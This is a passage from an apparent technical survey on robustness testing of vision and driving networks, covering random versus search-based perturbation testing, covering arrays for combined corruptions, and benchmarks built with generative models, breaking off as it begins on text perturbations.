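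Query counts need the same care as failure rates. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, searched over edits to background, weather and surface material, with a cap of 100 queries per picture. They fooled the classifier ConvNeXt on 87% of pictures with an average of 13.8 queries, but that average excludes failed searches. If each failed search used all 100 queries, the average over all pictures is about 25.

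### What each approach can establish

Random sampling estimates how often failures occur. One random draw for each of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10 gives the failure rate to within about one percentage point, and anyone can repeat the measurement without access to the network's internals. The estimate applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. For example, half of all uniform draws between −30 and 30 degrees rotate the picture by more than 15 degrees, but few hand-held photographs are tilted that much.

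Search shows that a failure exists, and often which setting causes it, so a developer can reproduce and repair it. It also reveals weaknesses that don't show up in average accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to ImageNet training, accuracy under random draws rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, but accuracy under grid search barely moved, from 31.4% to 32.9%. Training on the worst of ten draws instead raised these figures to 73.2% and 52.8%. However, the share of pictures on which a search finds a failure doesn't measure how often the network would fail in use, because a network that fails at one of 775 settings gets the same worst-case result for a picture as one that fails at 700 of them.

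A compromise, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls probabilistic robustness, is to count an input as robust if the network is right on all but a small proportion of perturbations. The white van that a network recognised at 118 of 121 brightness settings has a failure rate of 2.5%, so it counts as robust with a tolerance of 5% but not with a tolerance of 1%. The tester then needs to report the tolerance and take enough draws to tell whether the failure rate is below it.

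Neither method can prove that no failure exists. A tester who sees no failures in 300 random draws on one picture can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the settings fail, but a narrow band of bad angles may remain. A search that finds no failure may have stopped at a local maximum, as the gradient search did. Ruling out failures requires checking every setting or a mathematical proof that covers the whole range, and even then the result would not cover a 35-degree tilt if the range stopped at 30.

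## Several perturbations at once: combination tests of driving networks

A photograph from a moving car in the rain contains both rain and motion blur, but most robustness benchmarks apply one perturbation at a time. Suppose a steering network needs lane markings at least 20 steps brighter than the road on the 0–255 scale. On a clear day the difference is 60. Rain or motion blur alone halves it to 30, so the network passes both tests. Together they reduce it to 15, and the network loses the lane, a failure that testing them separately would miss.

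Testing every combination is usually impossible. If each of ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions can be off or at one of five levels, there are 6¹⁵ settings, or about 470 billion.

### Covering every pair of values

Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many options. They usually rely on the finding that many faults need only one or two factors to appear. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, by Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, cites studies of spacecraft and medical software for this finding. A tester can then settle for a list of tests in which every combination of values for any two factors occurs at least once. The t-way coverage of a test set is the share of all combinations of *t* factor values that occur in at least one test. A covering array is a list of tests with 100% t-way coverage.

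A tester can build a covering array one factor at a time. Rain and blur, each on or off, have four combinations, so the tester starts with four tests. The tester then adds darkness, choosing its value in each test so that darkness on and darkness off each occur with every value of rain and of blur. The values off, on, on, off achieve this. No choice of four values works for a fourth factor, glare. If glare is set to off, on, on, on, then rain, blur and darkness each still have to occur without glare. A fifth test with those three on and glare off covers the missing pairs.

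| Test | Rain | Blur | Darkness | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | on |
| 4 | on | on | off | on |
| 5 | on | on | on | off |

Any two columns now contain all four combinations of on and off, so five tests replace sixteen.

The same counting works for the fifteen corruptions. They form 105 pairs, and each pair has 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of values, which makes 3,780 combinations to cover. Each test sets all fifteen corruptions and so covers 105 combinations, which means the tester needs at least 3,780/105 = 36 tests. The actual minimum is higher, because 36 tests would be enough only if no combination occurred twice, and with six values per corruption that is possible for at most three corruptions.

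Random testing needs more tests to cover the same pairs. Each random test has a 1 in 36 chance of containing a given pair of values, so 100 of them would miss about 6% of the 3,780 pairs. A tester would need nearly 300 to bring the expected number of missed pairs below one.

### Steering networks under combined transformations

*A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to three networks that predict a car's steering angle from camera pictures. The networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Rambo, came from a contest run by the online education company Udacity. The factors were seven transformations with ten values each.

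| Transformation | Values |
|---|---|
| Blur | Ten settings of four types of filter |
| Brightness | 10 to 100 added to each pixel |
| Contrast | Pixels multiplied by 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | 3 to 30 degrees |
| Scale | Enlargement by 1.5 to 6 times |
| Horizontal shear | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Translation | 10 to 100 pixels in each direction |

The team picked 19 photographs, one for each band of steering angles in the contest's test data. Angles run from −25 to 25 degrees, rescaled to between −1 and 1, so a difference of 0.1 is 2.5 degrees. For each photograph, they tried each of the 70 transformations alone and kept those that changed no network's predicted angle by more than 0.1. This left 16 to 50 transformations per photograph. ACTS, a program that adds factors one at a time as in the example above, then combined these into a 2-way test set of 33 to 126 tests for each photograph.

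A network passed a test if

$$|P_o-P_s|\le \text{threshold}$$

where *P*<sub>o</sub> is its angle for the original photograph and *P*<sub>s</sub> its angle for the altered one. The team used thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. This is prediction consistency with a tolerance.

At a threshold of 0.1, Rambo passed every test on eight of the 19 photographs. Chauffeur failed more than half of the tests on seven photographs, and Autumn did so on six. On one photograph, Chauffeur passed 16% of the tests while Rambo passed at least 96%. At 0.2, Rambo passed every test on 16 photographs, but Chauffeur and Autumn still failed more than a quarter of the tests on several.

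Every transformation in these tests had passed on its own, so single-transformation tests at the same settings and a threshold of 0.1 would have found none of these failures. The failures don't prove that the transformations interact, because small shifts can add up. Each transformation could move the angle by up to 0.1, and a test could apply several at once. Three shifts of 0.08 in the same direction would each pass at 0.1, but together they total 0.24, which exceeds both the 0.1 and 0.2 thresholds. To find which transformations caused a failure, a tester would have to switch them off one at a time and run the network again.

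The filter also removed valid pictures, because it used the networks' own outputs to decide what was valid. It was meant to exclude cases such as a dusk photograph darkened to black, but if a network steered badly on a clear picture, the filter discarded that transformation as invalid too. Rotations of 24 and 27 degrees failed the filter on all 19 photographs, yet a rotation of 30 degrees passed on at least one.

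Because a rotated or shifted road may call for a different angle, the team also tried a criterion that doesn't require knowing the correct angle. A test failed if the highest and lowest of the three networks' angles differed by more than a threshold. Over all 2,046 tests, 85% failed at a threshold of 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 32% at 0.3. These rates are weak evidence about the effect of the transformations, because the networks can disagree about an unaltered photograph. For the one photograph whose predictions the paper lists in full, the original angles were −0.76, −0.62 and −0.83, a gap of 0.21, which fails at 0.1 and 0.2 before any transformation.

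The study did not compare its tests with random combinations. In a follow-up, *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues compared their tests with an earlier tool, DeepTest, and left the comparison with random combinations to future work.

### DeepTest: choosing combinations by neuron coverage

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) used neuron coverage to decide which combinations to try. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's computing units, called neurons, whose output exceeds a cutoff, here 0.2, on at least one test picture. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where testers check how much of the code their tests have run.

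DeepTest starts from a photograph, picks two transformations and their strengths, mostly at random, and applies both. If the new picture activates neurons that no earlier picture did, the program keeps it, queues the two transformations to try again, and later applies further combinations to the picture. Otherwise it discards the picture. From 100 photographs it made 254 pictures that activated 88% of the neurons in Chauffeur's image-processing part. Applying the seven transformations one at a time, at ten strengths each, produced 7,000 pictures that activated 75%.

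For steering errors, Tian and colleagues compared the network's angle with a human driver's. With $\hat\theta_i$ for the driver's angle on photograph *i* and $\theta_{ti}$ for the network's angle after transformation *t*, a picture passes if

$$(\hat\theta_i-\theta_{ti})^2\le\lambda\,\text{MSE}_{orig}$$

MSE<sub>orig</sub> is the network's average squared error on unaltered photographs, and λ sets the tolerance. At λ = 5, the combined pictures produced 820 errors and the single transformations produced 330. Raising λ to 10 left 597 errors on the combined pictures but only 3 on the single transformations, so the combined pictures produced much larger errors.

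Part of that difference comes from how the errors were counted. For single transformations, Tian and colleagues left out every setting that moved the network's average squared error by more than 0.03, because the correct steering angle might have changed. They did not filter combinations this way. They checked the errors reported at λ = 5 by eye and judged 46 of the 820 from combinations and 27 of the 330 from single transformations to be false alarms.

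Neuron coverage is a doubtful guide. Its rank correlation with the steering angle was 0.78 for one network but only about −0.1 for Chauffeur and Rambo, which is weak support for the idea that activating new neurons means new behaviour. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) checked four kinds of neuron coverage against a complete list of the most informative combinations for an image classifier. One kind found 90 to 99% of them, depending on the measure of similarity to the original picture, and another found only 50% under one of the two measures.

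The 2021 follow-up measured only neuron coverage, not steering errors. Combined tests activated more neurons than an equal number of DeepTest's single transformations on 18 of 19 photographs for Rambo and on all 19 for Chauffeur. The study left DeepTest's own combinations out of the comparison because many might be invalid.

### Planning a test set from a list of conditions

In 2020 Gladisch and colleagues at Bosch used covering arrays to decide which pictures a test set should contain. Their example is a child running across a junction in front of a car. They listed ten factors, including time of day, fog, rain, street surface and the person's contrast with the background, whose values give 11,520 combinations. The program PICT covered every pair of values with 21 tests and every combination of three values with 73.

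They then drew tests at random to imitate unplanned data collection. Sets of 21 random tests missed about 28 of the 321 pairs on average, and sets of 50 missed about three. Sets of 100 usually covered every pair. The planned set is therefore about a fifth the size of a random set that usually achieves full coverage. This reduction matters if someone has to stage and photograph each scene, but makes little difference if a computer generates the pictures.

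PICT can also measure how many pairs an existing collection covers. Gladisch and colleagues recorded which of 34 labels, such as "truck" and "tunnel", appeared in each picture of Cityscapes, a public set of street scenes. The 2,307 training pictures covered 89.8% of the pairs, and the 464 validation pictures covered 82.9%, partly because none of them showed a tunnel.

They did not run a network on these sets, so the results show coverage, not failures. NIST, the US standards institute where two of the steering study's four researchers worked, cites a 2023 comparison by Klück, Li, Tao and Wotawa that looked at failures in driving systems. Tests that covered every combination of three factor values found all the listed types of fault, while random and search-based testing did not do so in every experiment.

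### Order, readability and the choice of levels

The order of perturbations can change the resulting image. If a pixel has the value 100, doubling it for contrast and then adding 50 for brightness gives 250. Adding 50 first and then doubling gives 300, which the program caps at 255. Chandrasekaran and colleagues always applied their seven transformations in alphabetical order and reported that other orders made little difference, but their list omits noise and compression, for which order matters. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) treats each order as a separate test. Its six corruptions give 30 ordered pairs, and sampled sequences of three to six corruptions bring the total to 160 tests. To imitate a camera, a tester can instead fix the order, because fog lies in front of the lens, motion blur arises during the exposure, the sensor adds noise, and compression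 comes last.

Some combinations cannot occur. Gladisch and colleagues assumed, as an illustration, that a wet or icy street always reflects light, and this rule removed 2,304 of the 11,520 combinations. PICT accepts such rules and builds a covering array that leaves out the combinations they forbid.

Unreadable pictures are a bigger problem for covering arrays of corruptions, which save tests by combining many pairs in each picture. If the six values of each corruption occur about equally often, an average test applies twelve or thirteen of the fifteen corruptions, and nobody could recognise the object. If the tester allows only two corruptions per picture, each test covers a single pair of active levels, and the set needs 105 × 25 = 2,625 tests. With three per picture it needs 875. ImageNet-C has 75 corrupted versions of each photograph, so a readable set that covers every pair would be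 at least eleven times as large. It would also include pairs of level 5 corruptions, although a single corruption at level 5 can already hide the object.

A tester could instead discard combinations that damage the picture too much. In TestifAI, Arif and colleagues suggest doing this with the Kernel Inception Distance, a relative of the Fréchet Inception Distance. They judged street scenes generally valid at scores up to about 0.06. Two combinations of four perturbations had severity levels adding up to 10, but the one with levels 1, 1, 3 and 5 scored about 0.04 and the one with levels 1, 4, 5 and 0 scored about 0.09. Adding up severity levels therefore does not identify the unreadable pictures. The distance doesn't always identify them either, since on CIFAR-10 some pictures with worse scores were easier to recognise than others with better scores.

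The coverage figure also depends on the values the tester lists for each factor beforehand. Nine test images can cover all pairs of values for four factors with three values each, since there are 54 pairs and each image covers six. If the tester splits every factor into six values instead, there are 216 pairs, and the same nine images cover 25% of them. A report of "100% pair coverage" therefore needs to list the values.

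### What coverage leaves out

Coverage measures only combinations of the factors the tester chose to include. Rambo looked the most robust of the three networks in the 2021 study, whose seven transformations did not include fog. DeepTest did include fog, and 4,112 of the 4,448 fog errors it reported at λ = 5 came from Rambo, against 201 from Chauffeur. A covering array over the 2021 study's transformations could have reached 100% coverage without revealing this weakness. However, DeepTest's fog is a weak stand-in for real weather. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports that the developers of a later tool, DeepRoad, argued that such filters cannot simulate complex conditions.

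Defenders of the method reply that a written list at least makes omissions visible and easy to fix. Gladisch and colleagues built 420 tests for a model of roads and lanes with 15 factors, then added road friction with four values. Restoring complete pair coverage took 63 new tests if all the old ones had used normal friction, and usually none if friction had varied at random. NIST adds that measures of how much code the tests have run, which work for ordinary software, don't apply to many AI components, so input coverage may be the only way to judge whether the testing was adequate.

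Coverage also does not reflect how often conditions occur. A covering array guarantees one test each for "snow at night" and "dry road at noon", so the share of failed tests does not estimate the share of failed journeys. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, weight the values of each condition so that important combinations need more pictures. Experts set the weights, and the calculation assumes that the conditions are largely independent, although fog and low sun often occur together. A tester can use the covering array to look for failures and a separate sample from real journeys to estimate how often they happen.

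A more serious gap is the small number of pictures per combination. An ordinary program that handles one input with a given pair of options will usually handle similar inputs too. A network may detect a child in one rainy picture at dusk and miss one in the next, so passing one test is weak evidence that it handles the combination. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had 19 photographs and tested each combination in their sets on one of them. Running every combination on a thousand pictures gives an accuracy for each, as in ImageNet-C, but requires a thousand times as many tests.

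### Do single-perturbation scores predict combined ones?

*TESTNAV* is the most complete evidence from 2026. Arif and colleagues tested all 1,296 combinations of four perturbations at six levels, counting "off" as a level, on four tasks (image classification, paraphrase recognition and two sets of programming problems). For each task, they listed the combinations for which no other harmed the model more without changing the input more, or changed the input less without harming the model less. They used two measures of closeness to the original input per task, which gave eight lists with 170 entries in total.

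| Active perturbations | Share of all 1,296 combinations | Share of the 170 entries |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5% | 18% |
| Two | 11.6% | 36% |
| Three | 38.6% | 33% |
| Four | 48.2% | 13% |

Single perturbations and pairs make up a far larger share of the lists than of all combinations, which supports the idea that a few factors cause most of the informative failures. Still, testing every perturbation alone and every pair would have found only 54% of the entries, and testing perturbations only one at a time would have found 18%.

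Finding a combination is harder than predicting its score. In TestifAI, Arif and colleagues tested five models on all single perturbations and pairs, which made up 91 of the 216 tests for each model. They then trained a simple statistical model on the results to predict accuracy under three perturbations at once. More than 90% of its predictions across all 216 tests were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy, but those tests include the ones it was trained on. Predictions were worse for handwritten digits and traffic signs than for street scenes, CIFAR-10 photographs and text. The results show that pairs provide much of the information needed to predict accuracy under three perturbations, but not that single perturbations would be enough, because the statistical model was always trained on pairs as well.

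*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tests models that process text, images and sound by corrupting several of these inputs at once. The combined corruption consistently lowered performance compared with clean inputs, but in most conditions the drop was no larger than the one from the most damaging single corruption. If a model already fails to use the sound, corrupting the images as well may lower performance only a little.

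Driving researchers now test combined conditions, but usually only a few. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) adds errors in position and heading to motion blur, so the car receives blurred images and inaccurate information about its own movement. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varies fog density and the height of the sun together in a driving simulator, and finds that the combination of dense fog, low light and partly hidden objects significantly degrades detection.

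Single corruptions may be good enough for ranking networks, since Agnihotri and colleagues found that scores on them correlate with scores on photographs of real bad weather, which changes several properties of a picture at once. But a carmaker that has already chosen a network needs to find the pair of conditions in which that network loses the lane, and a correlation across many networks cannot identify that pair.

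## Perturbed images made by generative models

A pixel filter applies a formula to an image's pixel values without any information about the objects shown. It can scatter white flecks over a photograph of a van, but it can't put snow only on the van's roof or only on the hedge behind it. It also can't move the van to a beach, turn its steel panels into wood, or show it from another side. Changes like these are semantic perturbations, and making them requires either a three-dimensional description of the scene or a model that can generate images.

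### Corruptions that follow depth

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, took an intermediate step. They kept the photograph but added depth, the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows. For fog, they use the standard optical formula

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here *R*(*x*) is the clean pixel, *A* is the light the fog scatters, *d*(*x*) is the depth and β is the fog's thickness. If β is 0.05 per metre, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 61% of their contrast and a van 60 metres away keeps 5%. ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance. Depth also lets the program blur only the parts of a scene that are out of focus, or smear near objects more than distant ones when the camera moves.

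Kar and colleagues' set has 20 corruptions, with severity levels matched to ImageNet-C's by SSIM, an image-similarity score. For example, their motion blur at level 3 has the same average SSIM as ImageNet-C's motion blur at level 3. This makes the two versions of one corruption comparable, but it does not make different corruptions, such as blur and noise, comparable with each other.

To check realism, they refocused 200 images with their method and with Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for visual effects. The errors of a network that estimates surface orientation had a correlation of 0.80 between the two versions. After Effects also simulates refocusing, so this is only indirect evidence about real photographs. Most photographs come without depth data, but a network can estimate it. Errors on images made with estimated depth had a correlation of 0.79 with errors on images made with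 measured depth.

Depth-based corruptions can change how training methods compare. ANT has a lower mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two perform similarly on the depth-based version. However, the only weather in the depth-based set is fog, and depth alone is not enough to draw snow on a roof.

### How an adapter produces graded snow

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) generates whole images with Stable Diffusion 2.0, a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from images. The model starts from random noise and removes a little at each of 100 steps, following a text prompt. The same random seed and prompt always give the same image.

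The simplest way to add snow is to run one seed with the prompts "a picture of a red fox" and "a picture of a red fox in heavy snow". This gives only two strengths, none and heavy, and the second fox may have a different pose. Dünkel and colleagues instead train an adapter, a small set of numbers that they add to the model's weights:

$$\theta^*=\theta+s\cdot\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

Here θ denotes the original weights, θ<sub>LoRA</sub> the adapter and *s* its scale. During training, the adapted model gets only the plain fox prompt, and its target is the sum of the original model's noise predictions for the plain and the snowy prompt. The adapter learns the direction from "fox" to "fox in heavy snow". At *s* = 0 the model is unchanged, and larger values push the picture further in that direction. The program leaves the adapter off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the layout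 forms, so the fox mostly stays where it was.

One set of 420,000 generated images covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight shifts are styles, such as cartoon, tattoo and sculpture, and six are heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. A separate adapter was trained for each combination of class and shift, which took about 2,000 hours of processor time. Each combination has images from 50 seeds at scales of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

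### What the filter discards

A strong adapter can destroy the object in an image. Human labellers judged 92% of snow and cartoon images to be clearly in their class at adapter scale 1.5, but only 71% at 2.5. These figures exclude seeds that failed even without an adapter.

Dünkel and colleagues combine four tests to remove the failures automatically. Two use CLIP to compare the image with a text naming the class, and two use CLIP and DINOv2 to compare it with the unshifted image from the same seed. The filter removes any image that fails at least two tests. On the labelled images, it removed 88% of those that had lost their class and 12% of those that had not. An older filter based on CLIP's text comparison removed 90% and 36%, respectively. Discarding over a third of the valid images makes a classifier look more robust than it is, because the discarded images tend to be hard to classify.

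The final benchmark has 192,168 images, 46% of those generated. A seed is kept only if its images at all six scales pass the filter. Every scale therefore has the same seeds, but this leaves only seeds whose images remain recognisable under the strongest shift. ResNet-50 recognises 91% of the benchmark's unshifted images, up from 74% in an earlier test on unfiltered ones. The filter evidently removed many badly drawn images, hard images or both.

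In a final check, two people looked at each of 300 random images and found three that did not show the class (1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 3%). The error matters more at high scales. If all three images came from scale 2.5, about 6% of the images at that scale would be invalid.

The filter may also favor some of the networks under test. Dünkel and colleagues kept ImageNet-trained networks out of the filter to avoid bias, but they tested CLIP and DINOv2 models. An image that CLIP can't match to its class is less likely to enter the benchmark, which is also used to test CLIP. CLIP and DINOv2 models have the lowest relative errors in the study, though their much larger training sets could also explain this.

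### How the order of networks changes

The study covers more than 40 classifiers, which differ in design, size and training. The accuracies are averaged over the 14 shifts. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, DeiT3 is a transformer, and VMamba is a state-space model, a newer design.

| Network | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 90% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% | 85% |
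| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% | 89% |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% | 87% |
| VMamba-B | 91% | 91% | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 88% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87% | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% | 86% |

ConvNeXt leads CLIP by six points without a shift, ties with it at scale 2 and trails by three points at scale 2.5. ConvNeXt is still ahead on average because half of the scales hardly affect either network.

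The order of the networks also depends on the shift. It stays the same at every scale under the cartoon shift, but under the painting shift, ViT, an older transformer, loses the least accuracy at low scales and the most at high ones.

Dünkel and colleagues conclude from the relative Corruption Error that state-space models are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. VMamba scores 0.574 on this measure, DeiT3 0.610 and ConvNeXt 0.686. On the plain Corruption Error, ConvNeXt is best at 0.359, followed by VMamba at 0.371 and DeiT3 at 0.396. As on ImageNet-C, the relative score favors networks that make more errors on unperturbed images.

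Their finding that self-supervised pre-training (learning from images without labels) helps more than extra labelled data is better supported, since three such methods scored between 0.636 and 0.732, compared with 0.926 for ordinary training on the same images. Extra labelled data gave 0.722, slightly better than the worst of the three. It is unclear which of the three is best, because the main results give DINOv1 0.636, ahead of MoCo v3 at 0.669, but the supplement lists DINOv1 at 0.676.

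Graded shifts can also be used to find each image's failure point, the smallest scale at which a classifier gets it wrong. Under snow, failures increase gradually. Under the cartoon shift, most networks fail suddenly around scale 1.5, possibly because ImageNet has a class called "comic book". Labeling a cartoon fox "comic book" counts as an error, even though the label describes the picture reasonably well.

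### Is adapter scale a unit of severity?

Raising the scale by 0.5 increased the strength of the shift, as measured by a CLIP-based score, in only 73% of cases. In a study with people, shifts such as snow, fog or cartoon style were clearly visible in 24% of images at scale 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5, the top scale. Part of a network's high accuracy at low scales therefore comes from images that have changed little.

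The 1,400 adapters were also trained separately, so scale 2 for a snowy fox may not be as severe as scale 2 for a foggy harp. Within one class and one shift, a higher scale usually means a more severe shift.

Generated weather may also be easier for a classifier than real weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a set of real photographs that includes bad weather, and tested it on real and generated images of the same ten kinds of object. Its accuracy was 70% in real snow, 66% in rain and 63% in fog, although the fog figure comes from only 24 photographs. On generated weather, its accuracy stayed near 95% up to scale 1.5 and was still higher at scale 3 than on real weather. The researchers attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as small or partly hidden objects and poor image quality. That is plausible, but the comparison can't rule out that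 generated snow is easier than real snow.

### Editing the caption of a real photograph

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra et al., 2023) starts from real photographs. One model captions a photograph, and a language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the type of picture. A diffusion model then redraws the photograph to match the new caption while keeping the rest. In one case, changing the dogs in front of a sled from huskies to schnauzers stopped ResNet-50 from recognising a dog sled, which revealed a reliance on breed that no pixel filter could have shown.

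The redrawing itself could cause errors, so Prabhu and colleagues added two controls. They redrew each photograph with its caption unchanged, and again with a random word in the caption replaced.

| Network | Original | Caption unchanged | Random word replaced | Targeted edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
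| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Regenerating images from their original captions lowers performance very little, but it also changes the images much less than editing the captions does. The Fréchet Inception Distance from the original images was 14 for unchanged captions, 52 for random word edits and 55 for targeted edits. Random edits are therefore the fairer control. They lowered CLIP's performance about three quarters as much as targeted edits did, and did not lower ConvNeXt's.

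Invalid labels are a larger concern. Fifteen people judged 50 of the edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95%. The targeted edits lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points, so if most of the other 5% count as errors, they could explain much of the drop. Some edits remove the labelled object by accident. For example, replacing a typewriter with a stapler leaves no space bar in a picture labelled "space bar".

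### Keeping only the images that fool several networks

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) generated images from prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field", combining 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. CLIP ViT-L/14 recognised 94 to 96% of these images, compared with 75% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the team kept only those that four chosen networks all got wrong. After human checks, 4,835 remained. On these, ResNet-101 scores 12.6% and a CLIP model outside the chosen four scores 21.9%.

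These scores measure how far a network shares the mistakes of the four networks used to select the images, not how often it fails on generated images in general. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 images, and the 300 that fool all four networks are selected. Networks A and B each misclassify 500 of the 10,000, an error rate of 5%. If the selected images include 240 of A's errors and 15 of B's, the error rates on the selected set are 80% for A and 5% for B.

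A control by Zhang and colleagues supports this reading. They selected real ImageNet photographs in the same way, and the outside CLIP model scored 11.1% on them, lower than on the generated images. They take this as evidence that failures on generated images carry over to new networks about as well as failures on natural ones. The control also shows that selection can produce scores this low even without unusual backgrounds or materials. The drops in LANCE are easier to interpret because its filters check the edit and the image quality, not whether a network failed.

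Selection collects invalid images, as a worst-case search does. If the generator in the example draws the wrong object in 1% of its 10,000 images, nearly all 100 will fool every network, and they could make up a third of the selected 300. In ImageNet-D, graduate students screened the images, and 679 online workers then reached 91% agreement. That leaves far too few doubtful labels to explain network accuracies near 10%.

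On ImageNet-D, the accuracy of a model that answers in text can't be compared with that of a classifier. A classifier chooses among many labels, but Zhang and colleagues asked the models that answer in text to choose between the correct object and the wrong answer that CLIP ranked most likely, so guessing gives 50%. LLaVA's 49.7% is therefore no better than guessing, although it is higher than one classifier's 12.6%.

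They also found that DeepAugment lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 81.7 to 70.3 but slightly reduced its accuracy on ImageNet-D, from 10.2% to 9.4%. They conclude that ImageNet-C does not represent real robustness in their setting. However, one of the four networks used to select the images was a ResNet-50, so any ResNet-50 starts near zero on them, which makes improvements harder to see.

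### Errors that come from the generator

Images from newer generators still differ from real ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) recreates eight ImageNet classes with four recent generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. Many of the images look like photographs to people, but a network easily learned to tell them from real ones. Higher error on the generated images still generally went with higher error on real ones, which supports using generated images to compare networks more than to predict an exact failure rate.

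A tester can reduce the effect of generator artefacts by passing the unaltered images through the same generator. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) does this in a test with unusual pictures, such as animals with the wrong number of legs, by using one image model for both the ordinary and unusual pictures. This control only accounts for artefacts common to all the generator's output. Generators make more mistakes on unusual requests, and the study had to reject many pictures, which is consistent with image models favouring familiar forms. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that diffusion-based editors frequently added visible artefacts or altered the object itself when asked for graded changes.

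Editing an image is more likely to make its labels wrong when every pixel is labelled. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the colour, material, size or position of objects in real photographs and reuses the existing outlines. Ordinary editors often alter pixels outside the object, so recolouring a bus also changes the street around it. The paper uses the object's outline to confine each edit, discards poor images and excludes damaged regions from the score with a segmentation network. This exclusion could make the test too easy if the network also removes regions that are merely hard to segment, whereas ImageNet-D's selection risks making its test too hard.

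Among the 13 networks tested, large models that accept any category name were no more robust to changes in size and position than networks with a fixed list of categories.

### Weather in driving scenes

If the weather in a driving scene changes but the road and traffic stay the same, the correct path for the car should usually stay the same too. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the image generator Flux to restyle 2,304 real scenes in ten ways, including heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk and a toy-like look. They then tested three planners, which are networks that turn camera images into a path for the car. On five of the styles, the planners' driving scores, which combine safety, progress and comfort, fell by 5.8 to 10.1%. The scores fell by only 0.7 to 1.0% when Wang and colleagues replaced the planners' image-processing part with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision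 model that they left unchanged.

The baseline for the restyled scenes was the original photographs, not versions that Flux had regenerated in their original style, so some of the performance loss may come from Flux itself. Flux probably did not often move lanes or delete cars, though, because the planners with DINOv3 would have lost more performance if it had.

The assumption that the path stays the same is weaker in heavy snow, where a careful driver slows down. Among the progress and safety measures for the planner GTRS-Dense, progress fell most, from 81.8 to 75.9, while the collision measure fell only from 99.0 to 97.7. Some of the lost progress could be justified caution, but in at least one scene the planner almost stopped on a road that it had driven normally in the original image.

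*Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (2026) compares a planner's results on two sets of generated driving videos. The control set recreates the original videos with the same layout, vehicles and movement, while the other set changes the vehicles and manoeuvres. The edited videos harmed the planner's results more than the control videos did.

Video generators that change the weather in a scene must make the new weather look real and keep everything else the same, and these requirements can conflict. *RealWeather* (2026) evaluates its converted driving videos on both and reports better results than simulators and general video editors. Nobody can film the same traffic in both clear weather and a storm, so the method makes artificial clear versions of real bad-weather videos and trains on the pairs.

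Realism and label preservation conflict most in heavy fog. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) converts the weather in driving videos using an explicit description of the scene's surfaces and light. It lists balancing dense fog against preserving the distant background as an open problem, along with the spray that vehicles throw up. If the generator keeps a distant lorry visible, the label is preserved but the fog is too thin. If the fog hides the lorry, the weather is realistic, but a test that still requires the network to find the lorry is no longer valid.

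## Text perturbations: from typing errors to rewritten prompts

Changing one letter can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas fog has to be dense before it hides a lorry in an image. For example, a typo that turns "not" into "now" changes the complaint "my kettle has not arrived" into a confirmation of delivery. Testers of language systems therefore have to check that even the mildest perturbations are valid.

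The table shows one sentence from such a complaint, altered in the main ways that testers use. The system must decide whether the customer has received the kettle.

| Family | Alteration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | | The kettle I ordered on 3 May has not arrived. |
| Character | Typing errors | The kettel I orderd on 3 May has not arrived. |
| Character | Scanning errors | The kett1e l ordered on 3 May has not arrived. |
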